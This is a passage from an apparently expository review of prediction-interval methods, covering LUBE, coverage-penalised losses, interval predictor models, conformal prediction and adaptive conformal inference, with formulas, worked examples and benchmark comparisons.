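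Most of the work on this problem concerns the coverage condition, which is difficult for two reasons. Coverage is a count of the outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and standard training methods can't handle such a count. Also, a model that barely reaches 90% coverage on its training cases will usually cover less than 90% of new ones.

### LUBE

For neural networks, this approach starts with lower upper bound estimation, or LUBE. Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Upper Bound Estimation Method for Construction of Neural Network-Based Prediction Intervals*, objected that existing methods relied on restrictive assumptions about the data and needed massive amounts of computing. Their network has two outputs, one for each limit. If W is the average width, C the share of outcomes covered and R the range of outcomes in the data, their loss is

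(W / R) × ( 1 + exp( λ × max(0, 1 − α − C) ) )

When coverage is at or above the target, the bracket equals 2 and the learner can lower the loss only by narrowing the intervals. Below the target the bracket grows quickly. With λ = 50, a shortfall of 5 percentage points raises it from 2 to about 13. (Forecasters also use a close relative of this formula, the coverage width-based criterion, to score finished intervals.)

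Khosravi and colleagues believed that gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, could not minimise such a loss. They instead used simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the weights, keeping those that help and occasionally one that doesn't. Later researchers tried genetic, particle swarm and artificial bee colony algorithms, and applied LUBE to wind speeds, energy demand and landslides. *A Novel Neural Network-based Multi-objective Evolution Lower Upper Bound Estimation Method* (He, Zhu and Wang, 2024) extends LUBE for electricity load.

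Because the loss multiplies the width by the penalty, it equals zero whenever every interval has zero width, however bad the coverage is. Pearce and colleagues found that networks occasionally reached this useless solution.

### The high-quality loss

Pearce and colleagues replaced the product with a sum. For a batch of n cases, their loss is

W_in + λ × n / (α(1 − α)) × max(0, 1 − α − C)²

Here W_in is the average width of only those intervals that contain their outcome. Averaging over all the intervals would reward the network for shrinking an interval that misses its outcome.

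The penalty is derived by supposing that each interval contains its outcome independently with probability 1 − α. The number of hits in a batch of n would then have mean n(1 − α) and variance nα(1 − α). The penalty is λ times the squared shortfall from that mean, divided by the variance. With a 90% target and 85 hits out of 100, the shortfall is 5 and the variance is 9, so the ratio of squared shortfall to variance is 2.8. With 340 hits out of 400, coverage is again 85%, but the ratio is 11.1 because the larger batch is stronger evidence that coverage is too low.

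Gradient descent still can't use this loss directly. Moving a limit slightly usually doesn't change how many outcomes fall inside their intervals, so the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Only the width term has a slope, and it always pulls the limits inwards. Pearce and colleagues show this with ten evenly spaced outcomes, a lower limit fixed at 0.15 and a target of 80%. The best upper limit is 0.9, but gradient descent moves past it and keeps shrinking the interval.

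Their remedy is to count hits on a sliding scale:

hit = σ( s(y − L) ) × σ( s(U − y) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

They rescaled outcomes to a standard deviation of 1 and set s to 160. An outcome exactly on the upper limit counts as half a hit, one 0.01 inside it as 0.83 and one 0.01 outside it as 0.17. At 0.05 outside, the count is practically zero. Because the smoothed count has a slope, it provides some resistance to moving a limit past an outcome. But only outcomes very close to a limit have this effect, which may be one reason why training proved fragile. The method needed a lower learning rate than the method it was compared with and two to ten times as many passes through the data.

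A single network trained this way accounts for noise in the outcomes but not for uncertainty about the model. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained five networks from different starting weights. They averaged the networks' upper limits and added 1.96 times the standard deviation of those limits, then did the same for the lower limits but subtracted instead of adding.

They compared these ensembles with ensembles of mean–variance networks on ten public datasets, with a target coverage of 95% for both. They reported that the new intervals generally had coverage closer to 95% and were 11.6% narrower on average, but that average covers only eight of the datasets. On the other two, Boston housing and concrete strength, both methods fell short of 95%, and the new intervals covered more but were wider. The average also includes a 43% reduction on one small dataset about yachts, and without it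 the average is about 7%. The gain still looks real, because on the largest dataset, where the task is to predict the release years of songs, both methods covered 96% and the new intervals were 15% narrower.

Tests on artificial data suggest that the advantage comes from not assuming that the noise follows a symmetric bell curve. Mean–variance networks, which make that assumption, produced intervals about as wide as the new loss did when the noise was normal, but much wider ones when it was exponential.

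The high-quality loss gives no point prediction, which many users also want. *PIVEN* (2020) adds one to the training objective, as does QD+, a variant of the original method.

### Fixing the width and minimising misses

Rosenfeld and colleagues constrain width instead of coverage. The user sets a budget B for the average width, and the learner minimises the share of outcomes that fall outside their intervals. A user with a coverage target can try several budgets on held-out data and keep the smallest one that reaches it.

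Minimising the number of misses exactly is NP-hard, so they minimise a convex substitute. The model learns a centre f(x) and a width Δ(x) for each case, and the loss is the average of

max( 0, |y − f(x)| − Δ(x)/2 )

subject to the widths being non-negative and averaging at most B. An outcome inside its interval costs nothing, and an outcome outside costs its distance from the nearer limit. If f and Δ are both linear in the inputs, standard solvers find the global optimum.

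The substitute changes the goal more than it seems to. Suppose a penalty replaces the budget, so that the learner minimises the average width plus μ times the average distance outside the interval. This is the interval score with μ in place of 2/α, and its expected value is smallest at the equal-tailed interval. With a flexible model and plenty of data, the method would therefore return the intervals of quantile regression rather than the narrowest ones. The learner can still trade one case against another, which was the original attraction of the budget, only because the model is restricted.

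Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their method on all eight regression datasets in the public UCI repository that had between 1,000 and 10,000 cases and few missing or zero entries. They split each dataset at random 100 times, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, and used a linear model for every method. They compared methods at the same average interval width, chosen so that their own method missed about 10% of outcomes. Their method had the fewest misses on seven datasets and came a close second on the eighth.

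The most informative comparison is with a method that minimises the same loss with the same model class but gives every case the same width, so the difference in results comes from the varying widths. Letting widths vary cut the share of misses by roughly 20% over most of the range studied. If the fixed-width method missed 10% of outcomes, the varying-width method would miss about 8%.

The advantage over quantile regression is harder to interpret because, for linear models, the two methods minimise essentially the same loss, apart from regularisation and the rule that limits may not cross. Those differences, or the curve-fitting that Rosenfeld and colleagues needed to compare methods at equal widths, probably explain much of the advantage.

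### Relaxed quantile regression

Pouplin and colleagues avoid counting altogether. Their network has two outputs, a and b, and the loss depends on the product κ = (y − a)(y − b), which is negative exactly when y lies between a and b. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the loss is

- (1 − α) × κ, if y is outside the interval;
- −α × κ, if y is inside it.

This is the pinball loss applied to κ. The product doesn't depend on the order of a and b, so the larger output becomes the upper limit and crossing is not a problem.

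It takes only a few lines to see why the loss gives the right coverage. Let w be 1 − α when y is outside and −α when it is inside. The derivative of the loss is −w(y − b) with respect to a, and −w(y − a) with respect to b. At the minimum, both derivatives average zero, so their difference, w(b − a), must also average zero. Since b − a is a fixed positive width for a given input, the average of w is zero, which means

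(1− α) × P(outside) = α × P(inside)

This holds only if P(outside) = α.

The same two equations imply that the average of w × y is zero, so missed outcomes must have the same mean as covered ones. This is a poor way to place an interval for skewed data. With the waiting times, it gives an interval of 0.8 to 39 minutes, wider than the equal-tailed interval of 0.5 to 30. Unless it is also made to favour narrow intervals, the method can be worse than the one it was meant to improve.

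Pouplin and colleagues add a penalty of λ(b − a)²/2. Repeating the derivation with the penalty shows that coverage falls by exactly 2λ, so the modeller raises the training target by the same amount. With λ = 0.02, a modeller who wants 90% coverage trains for 94%. The penalty tends to narrow the intervals, although it doesn't guarantee the narrowest ones.

Their experiment on artificial data, with an 80% target, fits this analysis. When the noise was normal, ordinary quantile regression and both versions of the new loss all gave a width of 0.26. When the noise was skewed, ordinary quantile regression gave a width of 1.61, and the new loss gave widths of 1.72 without the penalty and 1.50 with it.

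They also trained small networks on 12 real datasets, with ten random seeds each and 90% target coverage. Two of the competing methods use simultaneous quantile regression, which trains one network to predict any quantile. One method takes the interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles, and the other takes the pair of quantiles that gives the narrowest 90% interval.

| Method | Datasets within 2.5 points of 90% | Average coverage error (points) | Datasets with narrowest or joint narrowest intervals |
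|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed quantile regression with width penalty | 12 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Ordinary quantile regression | 12 | 1.45 | 8 |
| All quantiles, 5% and 95% | 9 | 2.50 | 0 |
| All quantiles, narrowest pair | 5 | 3.73 | 1 |
| High-quality loss | 11 | 2.88 | 0 |

The fourth row is good evidence for Vapnik's advice. Choosing the narrowest pair from a set of estimated quantiles favours pairs that look narrow because of estimation errors, which lowers coverage. But the new method improves only slightly on ordinary quantile regression. It had the narrowest intervals on nine datasets, compared with eight for quantile regression, which suggests that fixing the quantiles in advance does less harm on real data than the theory implies.

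### Interval predictor models

Control engineers arrived at a similar idea independently, and with a stronger guarantee. Campi, Calafiore and Garatti (2009), in *Interval predictor models*, choose the narrowest model in a class whose intervals contain every observed outcome. In their simplest class, the interval for an input vector φ is

c·φ ± ( r‖φ‖ + γ )

where c is a vector of coefficients, ‖φ‖ is the length of φ, and r and γ are non-negative numbers. Minimising a weighted sum of r and γ, subject to the condition that all the data fall inside, is a linear programme, which computers solve easily.

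The guarantee concerns outcomes that nobody has seen yet. Suppose the N cases are independent draws from one distribution and the model has d adjustable numbers. Then the probability of ending up with a model whose coverage is below 1 − ε is at most

β = N! / ( (N − d)! d! ) × (1 − ε)^(N − d)

At most d of the cases determine the model, because only cases on the edge of the intervals prevent them from being narrower. The other N − d cases must all fall inside the intervals. If the true coverage is below 1 − ε, the probability that they all do is below (1 − ε)^(N − d). The fraction with the factorials is the number of ways to choose the d determining cases.

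With 300 cases and d = 3, coverage is at least 93.5% with 99% confidence. This holds whether or not the model class resembles the process that generated the data, though a badly chosen class makes the intervals wider. In one example, where the data follow a sine curve, adding a cubic term to a quadratic model cut the measure of width by about 35% but slightly weakened the guarantee, because d rose from 4 to 5.

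The guarantee is also of a stronger kind than the usual one for prediction intervals, which holds only on average over the datasets that might have been drawn. This guarantee lets the user be confident about the model learned from their particular dataset.

Covering every case makes the method very sensitive to outliers, so Campi and colleagues let the user discard k of the cases and extend the formula to account for this. In their demonstration, 300 outcomes follow the input closely, except that about 2% jump up or down by 1. With all the data, the margin at an input of 1 is about 1.04. After an algorithm discards the 10 cases whose removal helps most, the margin is about 0.21, and the overall measure of width falls by 83%. The coverage guaranteed at 99% confidence drops from 93.5% to 86.4%.

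This strong guarantee is limited to convex problems with few parameters, so it is not useful for a neural network with thousands of weights. Fan, Ge and Mukherjee (2023), in *UTOPIA*, also start by covering every case, but they do so to make training easy. They first find the narrowest band that contains all the training outcomes, which is a convex problem when the class of functions is convex. They then shrink the whole band by a single factor, which keeps its shape, until it contains a share 1 − α of the outcomes.

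### Choosing the narrowest model that passes

For larger models, the usual practice is to train several candidates, measure their coverage on held-out validation data, and keep the narrowest one that reaches the target. Chen and colleagues show that the chosen candidate can still fall short of the target coverage on new data.

Suppose the target is 95%, there are 500 validation cases, and a candidate's true coverage is 94%. The candidate will still reach 95% on the validation set by chance about one time in five. With 20 unrelated candidates like this, at least one will almost certainly pass. Candidates that cover too little also tend to be the narrowest, so the selection rule favors them.

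The remedy is a safety margin. Candidate j passes only if its coverage on n validation cases is at least

1 − α + q × s_j / √n

where s_j is the standard deviation of its hits and misses (1 for a hit, 0 for a miss). The multiplier q depends on how many candidates there are and how similar their errors are. Chen and colleagues compute it by simulating correlated normal variables, one for each candidate, so that with 90% confidence no candidate's validation coverage overstates its true coverage by more than its margin. In the example, a single candidate would have to cover about 96% of the validation cases, and the candidates in a set of 20 unrelated ones about 97%. Similar candidates make similar errors, so they need a smaller margin than unrelated ones.

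Chen and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets and five real ones, with a target coverage of 95%. They trained the candidate networks with different values of λ, minimising the squared width of the interval plus λ times the squared distance of the outcome outside it. They repeated each experiment and recorded the percentage of repetitions in which coverage on test data reached 95%, which they required to be at least 90%. The table shows that percentage, followed by the average width. A second version of their method uses one common margin for all candidates. CV+ is a conformal method that refits the model on different parts of the data.

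| Dataset | No margin | Margin for each candidate | Common margin | CV+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial 1 | 0%, 0.22 | 100%, 0.30 | 100%, 0.30 | 100%, 0.30 |
| Artificial 2 | 74%, 1.63 | 100%, 1.92 | 100%, 2.56 | 100%, 2.04 |
| Artificial 3 | 4%, 1.99 | 100%, 2.18 | 100%, 3.16 | 100%, 3.52 |
| Boston | 58%, 1.84 | 90%, 2.48 | 96%, 2.69 | 96%, 1.54 |
| Concrete | 28%, 1.61 | 86%, 2.38 | 96%, 2.64 | 88%, 1.41 |
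| Energy | 44%, 0.23 | 62%, 0.40 | 100%, 0.56 | 98%, 0.50 |
| Wine | 0%, 1.82 | 74%, 2.16 | 98%, 2.65 | 100%, 4.36 |
| Yacht | 80%, 0.15 | 92%, 0.22 | 100%, 0.30 | 92%, 0.34 |

Without a margin, the selected model missed the requirement on all eight datasets, and on two of them it never reached 95%. The candidate-specific margin met the requirement on five datasets and the common margin on all eight, but intervals with the common margin were 34% to 140% wider than those without one.

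The comparison with CV+ is mixed. CV+ met the requirement on seven datasets, and on Boston and Energy its intervals were narrower than those of any directly trained model that qualified. On Boston they were more than 40% narrower than those with the common margin. Direct learning did much better on the third artificial dataset and on Wine. Requiring 95% coverage in nine repetitions out of ten also puts conformal methods at a disadvantage, because they guarantee 95% only on average over datasets. A method whose average coverage was exactly 95% would reach that level in only about half of the repetitions.

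The margin also weakens one objection to direct learning, that a model trained for 90% intervals is useless to someone who wants 50% intervals. Because the candidates already range from narrow to wide, Chen and colleagues could use one validation set to pick intervals at 19 levels between 50% and 95%. All 19 reached their targets together in at least 90% of repetitions on five of the eight datasets with the candidate-specific margin, and on none without a margin. But the intervals at different levels can come from different networks, so the 50% interval may not lie inside the 90% one.

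### Newer baselines and newer losses

These comparisons date from 2018 to 2024 and were mostly with small networks, linear models and forests. The tabular foundation models that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2026 would be stronger competitors, since their coverage was generally close to 90% on 81 datasets without any adjustment. A 10% advantage in width over an ensemble of small networks is weak evidence of how directly trained intervals would compare with those from foundation models.

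The training methods have also improved. Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression*, extend the idea to outcomes with several components, such as a position in space, where the aim is the smallest region that contains the required share of outcomes. Their loss builds coverage in, so there is no penalty weight to balance against width. In one dimension it works as follows. Let c be the centre of the interval, h its half-width, and D the distance from c to the r-th furthest outcome. With 1,000 cases and a 90% target, r is 101, so that 900 outcomes lie within D of the centre. The learner minimises

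log h + D / h

For a given centre, this is smallest at h = D, where it equals log D + 1. The best centre therefore has the smallest D, which gives the shortest interval that contains 900 of the 1,000 outcomes. In regression, the centre and the scale become functions of the input, and the learner fits both together.

The problem is still not convex, and fitting controls coverage only on the training data. Braun and colleagues therefore set the coverage by rescaling the learned regions on a separate calibration set, which changes their size but not their shape.

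## The view that intervals should be calibrated on held-out data

Braun and colleagues calibrate the coverage of their regions after training, on held-out data. Researchers in conformal prediction would do the same for every interval predictor. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory of conformal prediction in a 2005 book, and statisticians such as Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman, Rina Barber and Emmanuel Candès have since extended it.

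They argue that nobody should trust an estimate of a model's errors that comes from the data used to fit it. In the regression with 10 coefficients and 30 cases, such an estimate was half as large as it should have been, though that regression has an exact correction. No such correction exists for most modern models, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) write in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that machine learning algorithms have generally proved hard to analyse directly. Conformal prediction makes that analysis unnecessary by treating the model as a black box. The modeller measures the model's errors on held-out cases and uses them to set the width of the intervals.

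The resulting intervals reach the target average coverage for any model, any distribution of outcomes and any number of held-out cases. The one condition is, roughly, that the new case comes from the same population as the held-out ones.

### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, goes back to a 2002 paper by Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman. It has five steps:

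1. Split the past cases at random into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Train a model f on the training set alone.
3. Give each calibration case a score that is large when the outcome fits the model badly. The usual choice is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|.
4. Sort the scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number.
5. For a new case x, return the range from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

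Suppose the model forecasts house prices and the calibration set has 19 sales. For 90% intervals, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the three largest errors are $38,000, $41,000 and $90,000, then q is the 18th smallest error, $41,000. A house with a forecast of $300,000 gets an interval from $259,000 to $341,000. The interval would be the same if the largest error were $900,000.

With only 8 sales, k is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, and there is no ninth score. The rule then sets q to infinity, so the interval is the whole number line. Eight errors can't support a 90% guarantee, because a ninth error will be larger than all of them one time in nine, or 11% of the time. A finite interval needs at least 9 calibration cases at 90%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

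### Why the guarantee holds

Cases are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are names drawn from a hat without replacement, though they are not independent.

The 19 sales and the new house, whose price is still unknown, have 20 scores in total. The model was not trained on any of these 20 cases, and the cases are exchangeable, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st (smallest) to 20th (largest). The new price falls outside its interval exactly when its score is larger than the 18th smallest of the other 19, which means it ranks 19th or 20th (leaving ties aside). This happens with probability 2/20, so the coverage is 90%.

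By the same argument, coverage is k/(n + 1) for any n when no scores are tied. Because k is rounded up, coverage is at least 1 − α, and it exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), as Romano and colleagues show for their version of the method. With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage is therefore between 90% and 90.1%. Tied scores can make it higher.

The proof does not depend on the accuracy of f. A model that forecast $300,000 for every house would also get 90% coverage, but with a very large q. A bad model makes the intervals wider, so users can tell from the width how bad it is.

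The proof depends on keeping the calibration cases out of training. If f had learned from the 19 sales, their errors would be smaller than the error on the new house, and the 20 scores would no longer be exchangeable. Exchangeability also fails if a modeller tries many models and keeps the one whose intervals are narrowest on the calibration set. Romano and colleagues tune inside the training set for this reason.

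Splitting leaves fewer cases for training the model. The original method, full conformal prediction, avoids this. The modeller guesses an outcome y for the new case, adds the case to the training data, refits the model, and scores all n + 1 cases. If the new case's score is among the largest 10%, the modeller discards the guess as implausible. The remaining guesses form the prediction set. The ranking argument still applies because all the cases play the same part in the fit. But every guess for every new case requires its own refit, which is rarely practical for a large neural network. Randahl, Hjort and Williams (2026), in *pintervals*, describe the choice between the two versions as a trade-off between statistical efficiency and computation.

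### How much the coverage varies

The 90% is an average over calibration sets, and by luck the errors in one user's set may be unusually small.

For continuous scores there is an exact formula for this luck. The actual coverage, given the calibration set, is the share of all future scores that lie below q. Replace each score by the share of the population below it, and the calibration scores become n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage is the k-th smallest of them. It follows a beta distribution with mean k/(n + 1) and variance

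k(n + 1 − k) / ( (n + 1)² (n + 2) )

| Calibration cases | Mean coverage at a 90% target | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 90.0% | 6.5 |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 90.0% | 0.30 |

When calibration sets have 19 cases, one in twelve gives intervals that cover less than 80% of future outcomes. When they have 1,000, nearly all give intervals that cover between 88% and 92%, which is good enough for most purposes.

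A user who wants more certainty can choose a higher score as the cutoff. With 1,000 cases, using the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st gives at least 90% coverage for 95% of calibration sets. This makes the calibrated interval a tolerance interval, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) also notes. Chen and colleagues' safety margin serves the same purpose, but they need a larger one because they choose among many candidates.

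### One width for everybody

Calibrating on absolute errors gives every interval the same width. In the two-group example, q would be about 3.85, which would cover practically all of the quiet group but only 80% of the noisy one. The overall guarantee would still hold, but users in the noisy group would have reason to complain.

The guarantee holds for any score, though, and Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the choice of score the user's most important decision. One alternative is to divide each error by an estimate of how large errors tend to be for that input. With the correct standard deviations of 1 and 3, the scaled errors would have the same distribution in both groups, q would be about 1.645, and multiplying q by each group's standard deviation would give the ideal intervals.

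That estimate is hard to get because it has to come from the training set, where the errors are too small. A neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly, and Romano and colleagues argue that its training errors are then of little use for predicting where the large errors will be. The calibration step makes up for this with a larger q, but the widths vary less than they should.

### Conformalized quantile regression

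Their own method starts from quantile regression, which already aims at intervals of varying width. A model learns the 5% and 95% quantiles, L(x) and U(x), on the training set. The score of a calibration case is

max( L(x) − y, y − U(x) )

The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer limit of the interval, with a minus sign if the outcome falls inside. For an interval from 10 to 20, an outcome of 23 scores 3, an outcome of 12 scores −2 and an outcome of 15 scores −5. The modeller finds q by the usual rule and returns the range from L(x) − q to U(x) + q. The intervals widen if they were too narrow, because q is positive, and shrink if they were too wide, because q is negative. A score based on absolute distance could not shrink them.

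The correction adds the same amount everywhere, which can leave coverage uneven. Suppose that in the two-group example the quantile model's intervals are 20% too narrow, ±1.32 and ±3.95, and cover 81% of each group. With plenty of calibration data, q is about 0.53. The corrected intervals, ±1.85 and ±4.48, cover 90% on average, but 94% of the quiet group and 86% of the noisy one. No conformal method can guarantee exact coverage for every input, so how evenly the misses are spread still depends on the quality of the original model.

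Romano and colleagues compared methods on 11 public datasets, on subjects such as medical spending, bike rentals and the strength of concrete, with 20 random splits of each. They used 80% of the cases for training and calibration, split equally between the two for the conformal methods, and aimed for 90% coverage. They divided each outcome by its mean absolute value so that they could average widths across datasets.

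| Method | Forest: width | Forest: coverage | Network: width | Network: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, one width | 2.24 | 90.0% | 2.16 | 89.9% |
| Conformal, scaled errors | 1.82 | 90.0% | 1.81 | 90.0% |
| Quantile regression, no calibration | 2.23 | 92.6% | 1.49 | 88.5% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.41 | 90.3% | 1.40 | 90.1% |

All the conformal methods reached their target coverage, as the theorem guarantees. The new method's intervals were about 35% narrower than constant-width intervals, and it beat both other conformal methods on 10 of the 11 datasets.

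The comparison with plain quantile regression is more surprising, because the uncalibrated models learned from twice as many cases and still had wider intervals. For forests, at least, much of the gain probably comes from tuning. Quantile forests tend to cover more cases than intended, so Romano and colleagues used cross-validation to choose which quantiles to estimate, and the calibration step then restored any lost coverage. Without calibration, such tuning would risk leaving coverage too low. When they corrected each limit separately, which controls the misses on each side, the intervals became 11% to 13% wider.

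Another method combining quantile regression with conformal prediction appeared in the same year. In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, Sesia and Candès (2019) proved that, under additional assumptions, both methods approach the ideal intervals in large samples. They also found that Romano and colleagues' version typically gave narrower intervals on real and simulated data.

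The correction matters more for some models than for others. It was badly needed for the XGBoost quantile models in *FETS Benchmark*, but it is mainly a safeguard for the tabular foundation models that Zhao and colleagues tested. The same method can also adjust intervals of unknown origin, such as those a language model states in words.

### Skewed outcomes and the growing number of scores

Conformalized quantile regression starts from an equal-tailed interval, which is longer than necessary when outcomes are skewed. Several later methods calibrate intervals closer to the shortest one. Conformal histogram regression, which Matteo Sesia and Yaniv Romano published in 2021, estimates a histogram of the outcome for each case and finds the shortest range that contains enough probability.

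*Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals* replaces the histogram with many quantiles, which is faster. The quantiles cut the range of outcomes into slices that have equal probability but different widths. For each calibration case, the method starts with the narrowest slice and keeps adding the narrower of the two neighbouring slices until the interval contains the outcome. The score is the number of slices used. For the waiting times with a mean of 10 minutes, the ten equally likely slices begin at 0, 1.1, 2.2, 3.6 minutes and so on, each wider than the one before. The method therefore starts at zero and works upwards, and the first nine slices cover 0 to 23 minutes, the shortest 90% interval.

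In practice the method needs far more than ten slices, because the scores are whole numbers and many cases tie. A variant breaks ties by the width of the last slice added and gets slightly narrower intervals. *Conformal Thresholded Intervals for Efficient Regression* (2024) describes a related method that keeps all sufficiently short slices, even if they aren't adjacent. Its prediction sets can therefore have several pieces, which makes them smaller when outcomes cluster around two values but is awkward for a user who wants a single range.

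By 2025 there were so many variants of conformal regression that Bao, Colombo and colleagues (2025) set out to survey most of them and test eight of the best known in *A Review and Comparative Analysis of Univariate Conformal Regression Methods*, noting that few studies had compared them directly. Since all the variants have essentially the same average coverage guarantee, they can be compared only on the width of their intervals and how well the widths follow the difficulty of each case.

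A wider comparison supports the general claim that intervals should be calibrated on held-out data more than it supports any one calibration method. Dewolf (2021) tested Bayesian, ensemble, direct and conformal methods on benchmark data and found that performance varied widely across datasets. The paper attributes this to some methods relying on assumptions that some datasets violate. It treats conformal prediction both as one of the methods compared and as a general calibration step for the others, and the second role seems more important.

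### When the future doesn't resemble the calibration data

The main objection to calibrating on held-out data is that the guarantee still depends on one assumption, exchangeability. This is a weaker assumption than normal noise or a correct model, but it's false wherever things change over time, and forecasts are usually about the future. Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, calls the dependence between successive observations a fundamental violation of the assumption behind the standard guarantee.

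Coverage can fall far below its target if the noise changes after calibration. Suppose a modeller calibrates intervals of ±1.645 when the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the standard deviation then doubles. Coverage drops from 90% to 59%. Calibrating on a million cases from before the change would still give about 59%, because more old data only estimates the old interval width more precisely.

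If the mix of inputs changes but outcomes depend on the inputs as before, the modeller can reweight the scores. For example, if patients over 65 make up 20% of the calibration set and 40% of the new population, each of their scores counts double and each younger patient's score counts for three quarters. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, point out that this works only if the modeller knows the ratio between the old and new populations or can estimate it very accurately.

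A cruder remedy is to fix larger weights for recent cases in advance. The intervals can then fall short of their target coverage. Wang and Girolimetto (2026) explain in *conformalForecast* that this shortfall has an upper bound, which depends on how different the data would look if the new case swapped places with an old one. The bound is small when the data change slowly, but a user who doesn't know how fast they are changing can't calculate it.

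### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès gave up on modelling the change and corrected for its effects instead. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, applies when forecasts come one after another and each outcome arrives before the next forecast. At step t the modeller uses a working miss rate α_t and takes q as the 1 − α_t quantile of the calibration scores. After seeing the outcome, the modeller sets

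α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a small step size. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. At a 90% target, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, so the next interval is a little wider, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits undo one miss, which is the right balance for 90% coverage.

If α_t falls below 0, the interval becomes the whole number line, so it cannot miss and α_t rises. If α_t rises above 1, the interval is empty, so it always misses and α_t falls. As a result, α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

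The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps,

α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ × ( Tα − number of misses )

The left side is bounded, so the number of misses stays close to Tα. For these settings, starting from α_1 = 0.1, Gibbs and Candès bound the gap between the share of misses and α by 181/T. That bound allows for α_t rising to 1, which happens when there are too many hits. The same sum gives a tighter limit on too many misses, because α_t can fall only from 0.1 to −0.005, a drop equivalent to 21 misses beyond Tα. After 1,000 forecasts there can be at most 121 misses, or 12.1%. The result needs no assumption about the data and would hold even if an adversary chose the outcomes.

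### What the long-run guarantee leaves open

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it concerns only the average over the stream. The 21 surplus misses may all fall in the same month, possibly during a financial crisis. Wang and Girolimetto add that long-run calibration does not imply coverage at each time, over every stretch of time, or of a whole forecast path at once.

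Average coverage can be right even when some intervals are too wide to be useful. If the modeller in the earlier example keeps the old calibration scores after the noise doubles, the interval has to reach ±3.29 to cover 90% again. That is the 99.9% quantile of the old errors, so α_t has to settle near 0.001. A single miss then lowers α_t to −0.0035, and the next seven intervals are infinite. Gibbs and Candès largely avoid this by refitting the model and recomputing the scores on recent data, so α_t needs less adjustment.

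They also prove a result about single steps, but it needs more assumptions. The environment must follow a stable random process (a hidden Markov model), the method must have been running for a while, and the model and its scores must stay fixed. Their bound on the typical gap between the miss rate at any one step and α then depends on how fast the ideal working rate moves. If that rate doesn't move and the scores are perfect, the bound at γ = 0.005 is about 5 percentage points. A larger γ follows changes faster but makes the interval width vary more, and they leave the choice of γ as an open problem.

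Their first experiment forecast the daily volatility of share prices with a standard model, GARCH, refitted on the latest 1,250 trading days, about five years. They aimed for 90% coverage and tracked it over two-year windows. They show the version with a fixed α clearly failing on four of the 12 stocks they examined, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. The adaptive version's coverage stayed within the range that independent hits and misses would produce, and it did well on all 12 stocks.

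That result depended on using each error divided by the predicted volatility as the score. When they used the plain error instead, coverage swung much more widely, with or without the adaptive updates. So the updates work best when the model already accounts for most of the change.

The second experiment imitated election night in 2020, when *The Washington Post* used conformalized quantile regression to forecast county vote totals. Eastern counties report before western ones, so the counties that have reported are a poor sample of those still to come. Gibbs and Candès ordered about 3,000 counties by time zone and forecast the votes for Joe Biden. Coverage fell at each change of time zone with a fixed α but stayed close to 90% with the adaptive rule.

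Gibbs and Candès note that these are only two domains. In both, outcomes arrive immediately. Forecasts several steps ahead are harder because the modeller has already issued more intervals by the time an error shows up. Wang and Girolimetto report that nobody has established the long-run guarantee for the usual extension of the method to this setting, though related methods that adjust q directly, instead of the miss rate, do have one under certain conditions. They tested five calibration methods on forecasts of Australian electricity prices in five regions, 15 to 60 minutes ahead. Coverage over the whole period was generally close to its target, but in shorter windows it varied with the method and the horizon.

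### A test on data streams

The largest of these comparisons also had the least favorable results. In *Adaptive approaches towards fully incremental prediction interval for data stream regression*, Sun, Pfahringer and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive conformal inference and four other online conformal methods on 16 data streams, some real (house prices, traffic, electricity) and some artificial with built-in changes. Every method used the same point predictor and aimed for 95% coverage.

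Their own method, AdaPI, is much simpler. It takes the interval a normal distribution with the current error variance would give and multiplies its width by a factor that depends on the coverage so far. In the linear version, the factor is 1 when coverage is 95%, 1.9 when it is 90% and 0.1 when it is 100%. AdaPI has no long-run guarantee, only an informal argument that assumes the data don't change.

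They ran everything twice, calibrating first on all past cases and then on only the latest 500. The table gives averages over the 16 streams, with widths as percentages of the outcome's range.

| Method | Calibration data | Average distance from 95% (points) | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal intervals, unadjusted | none | 1.63 | 28.5 |
| AdaPI, linear | all past cases | 0.76 | 27.4 |
| AdaPI, linear | latest 500 | 0.60 | 28.3 |
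| Adaptive conformal inference | all past cases | 1.51 | 34.9 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | latest 500 | 0.04 | 42.5 |

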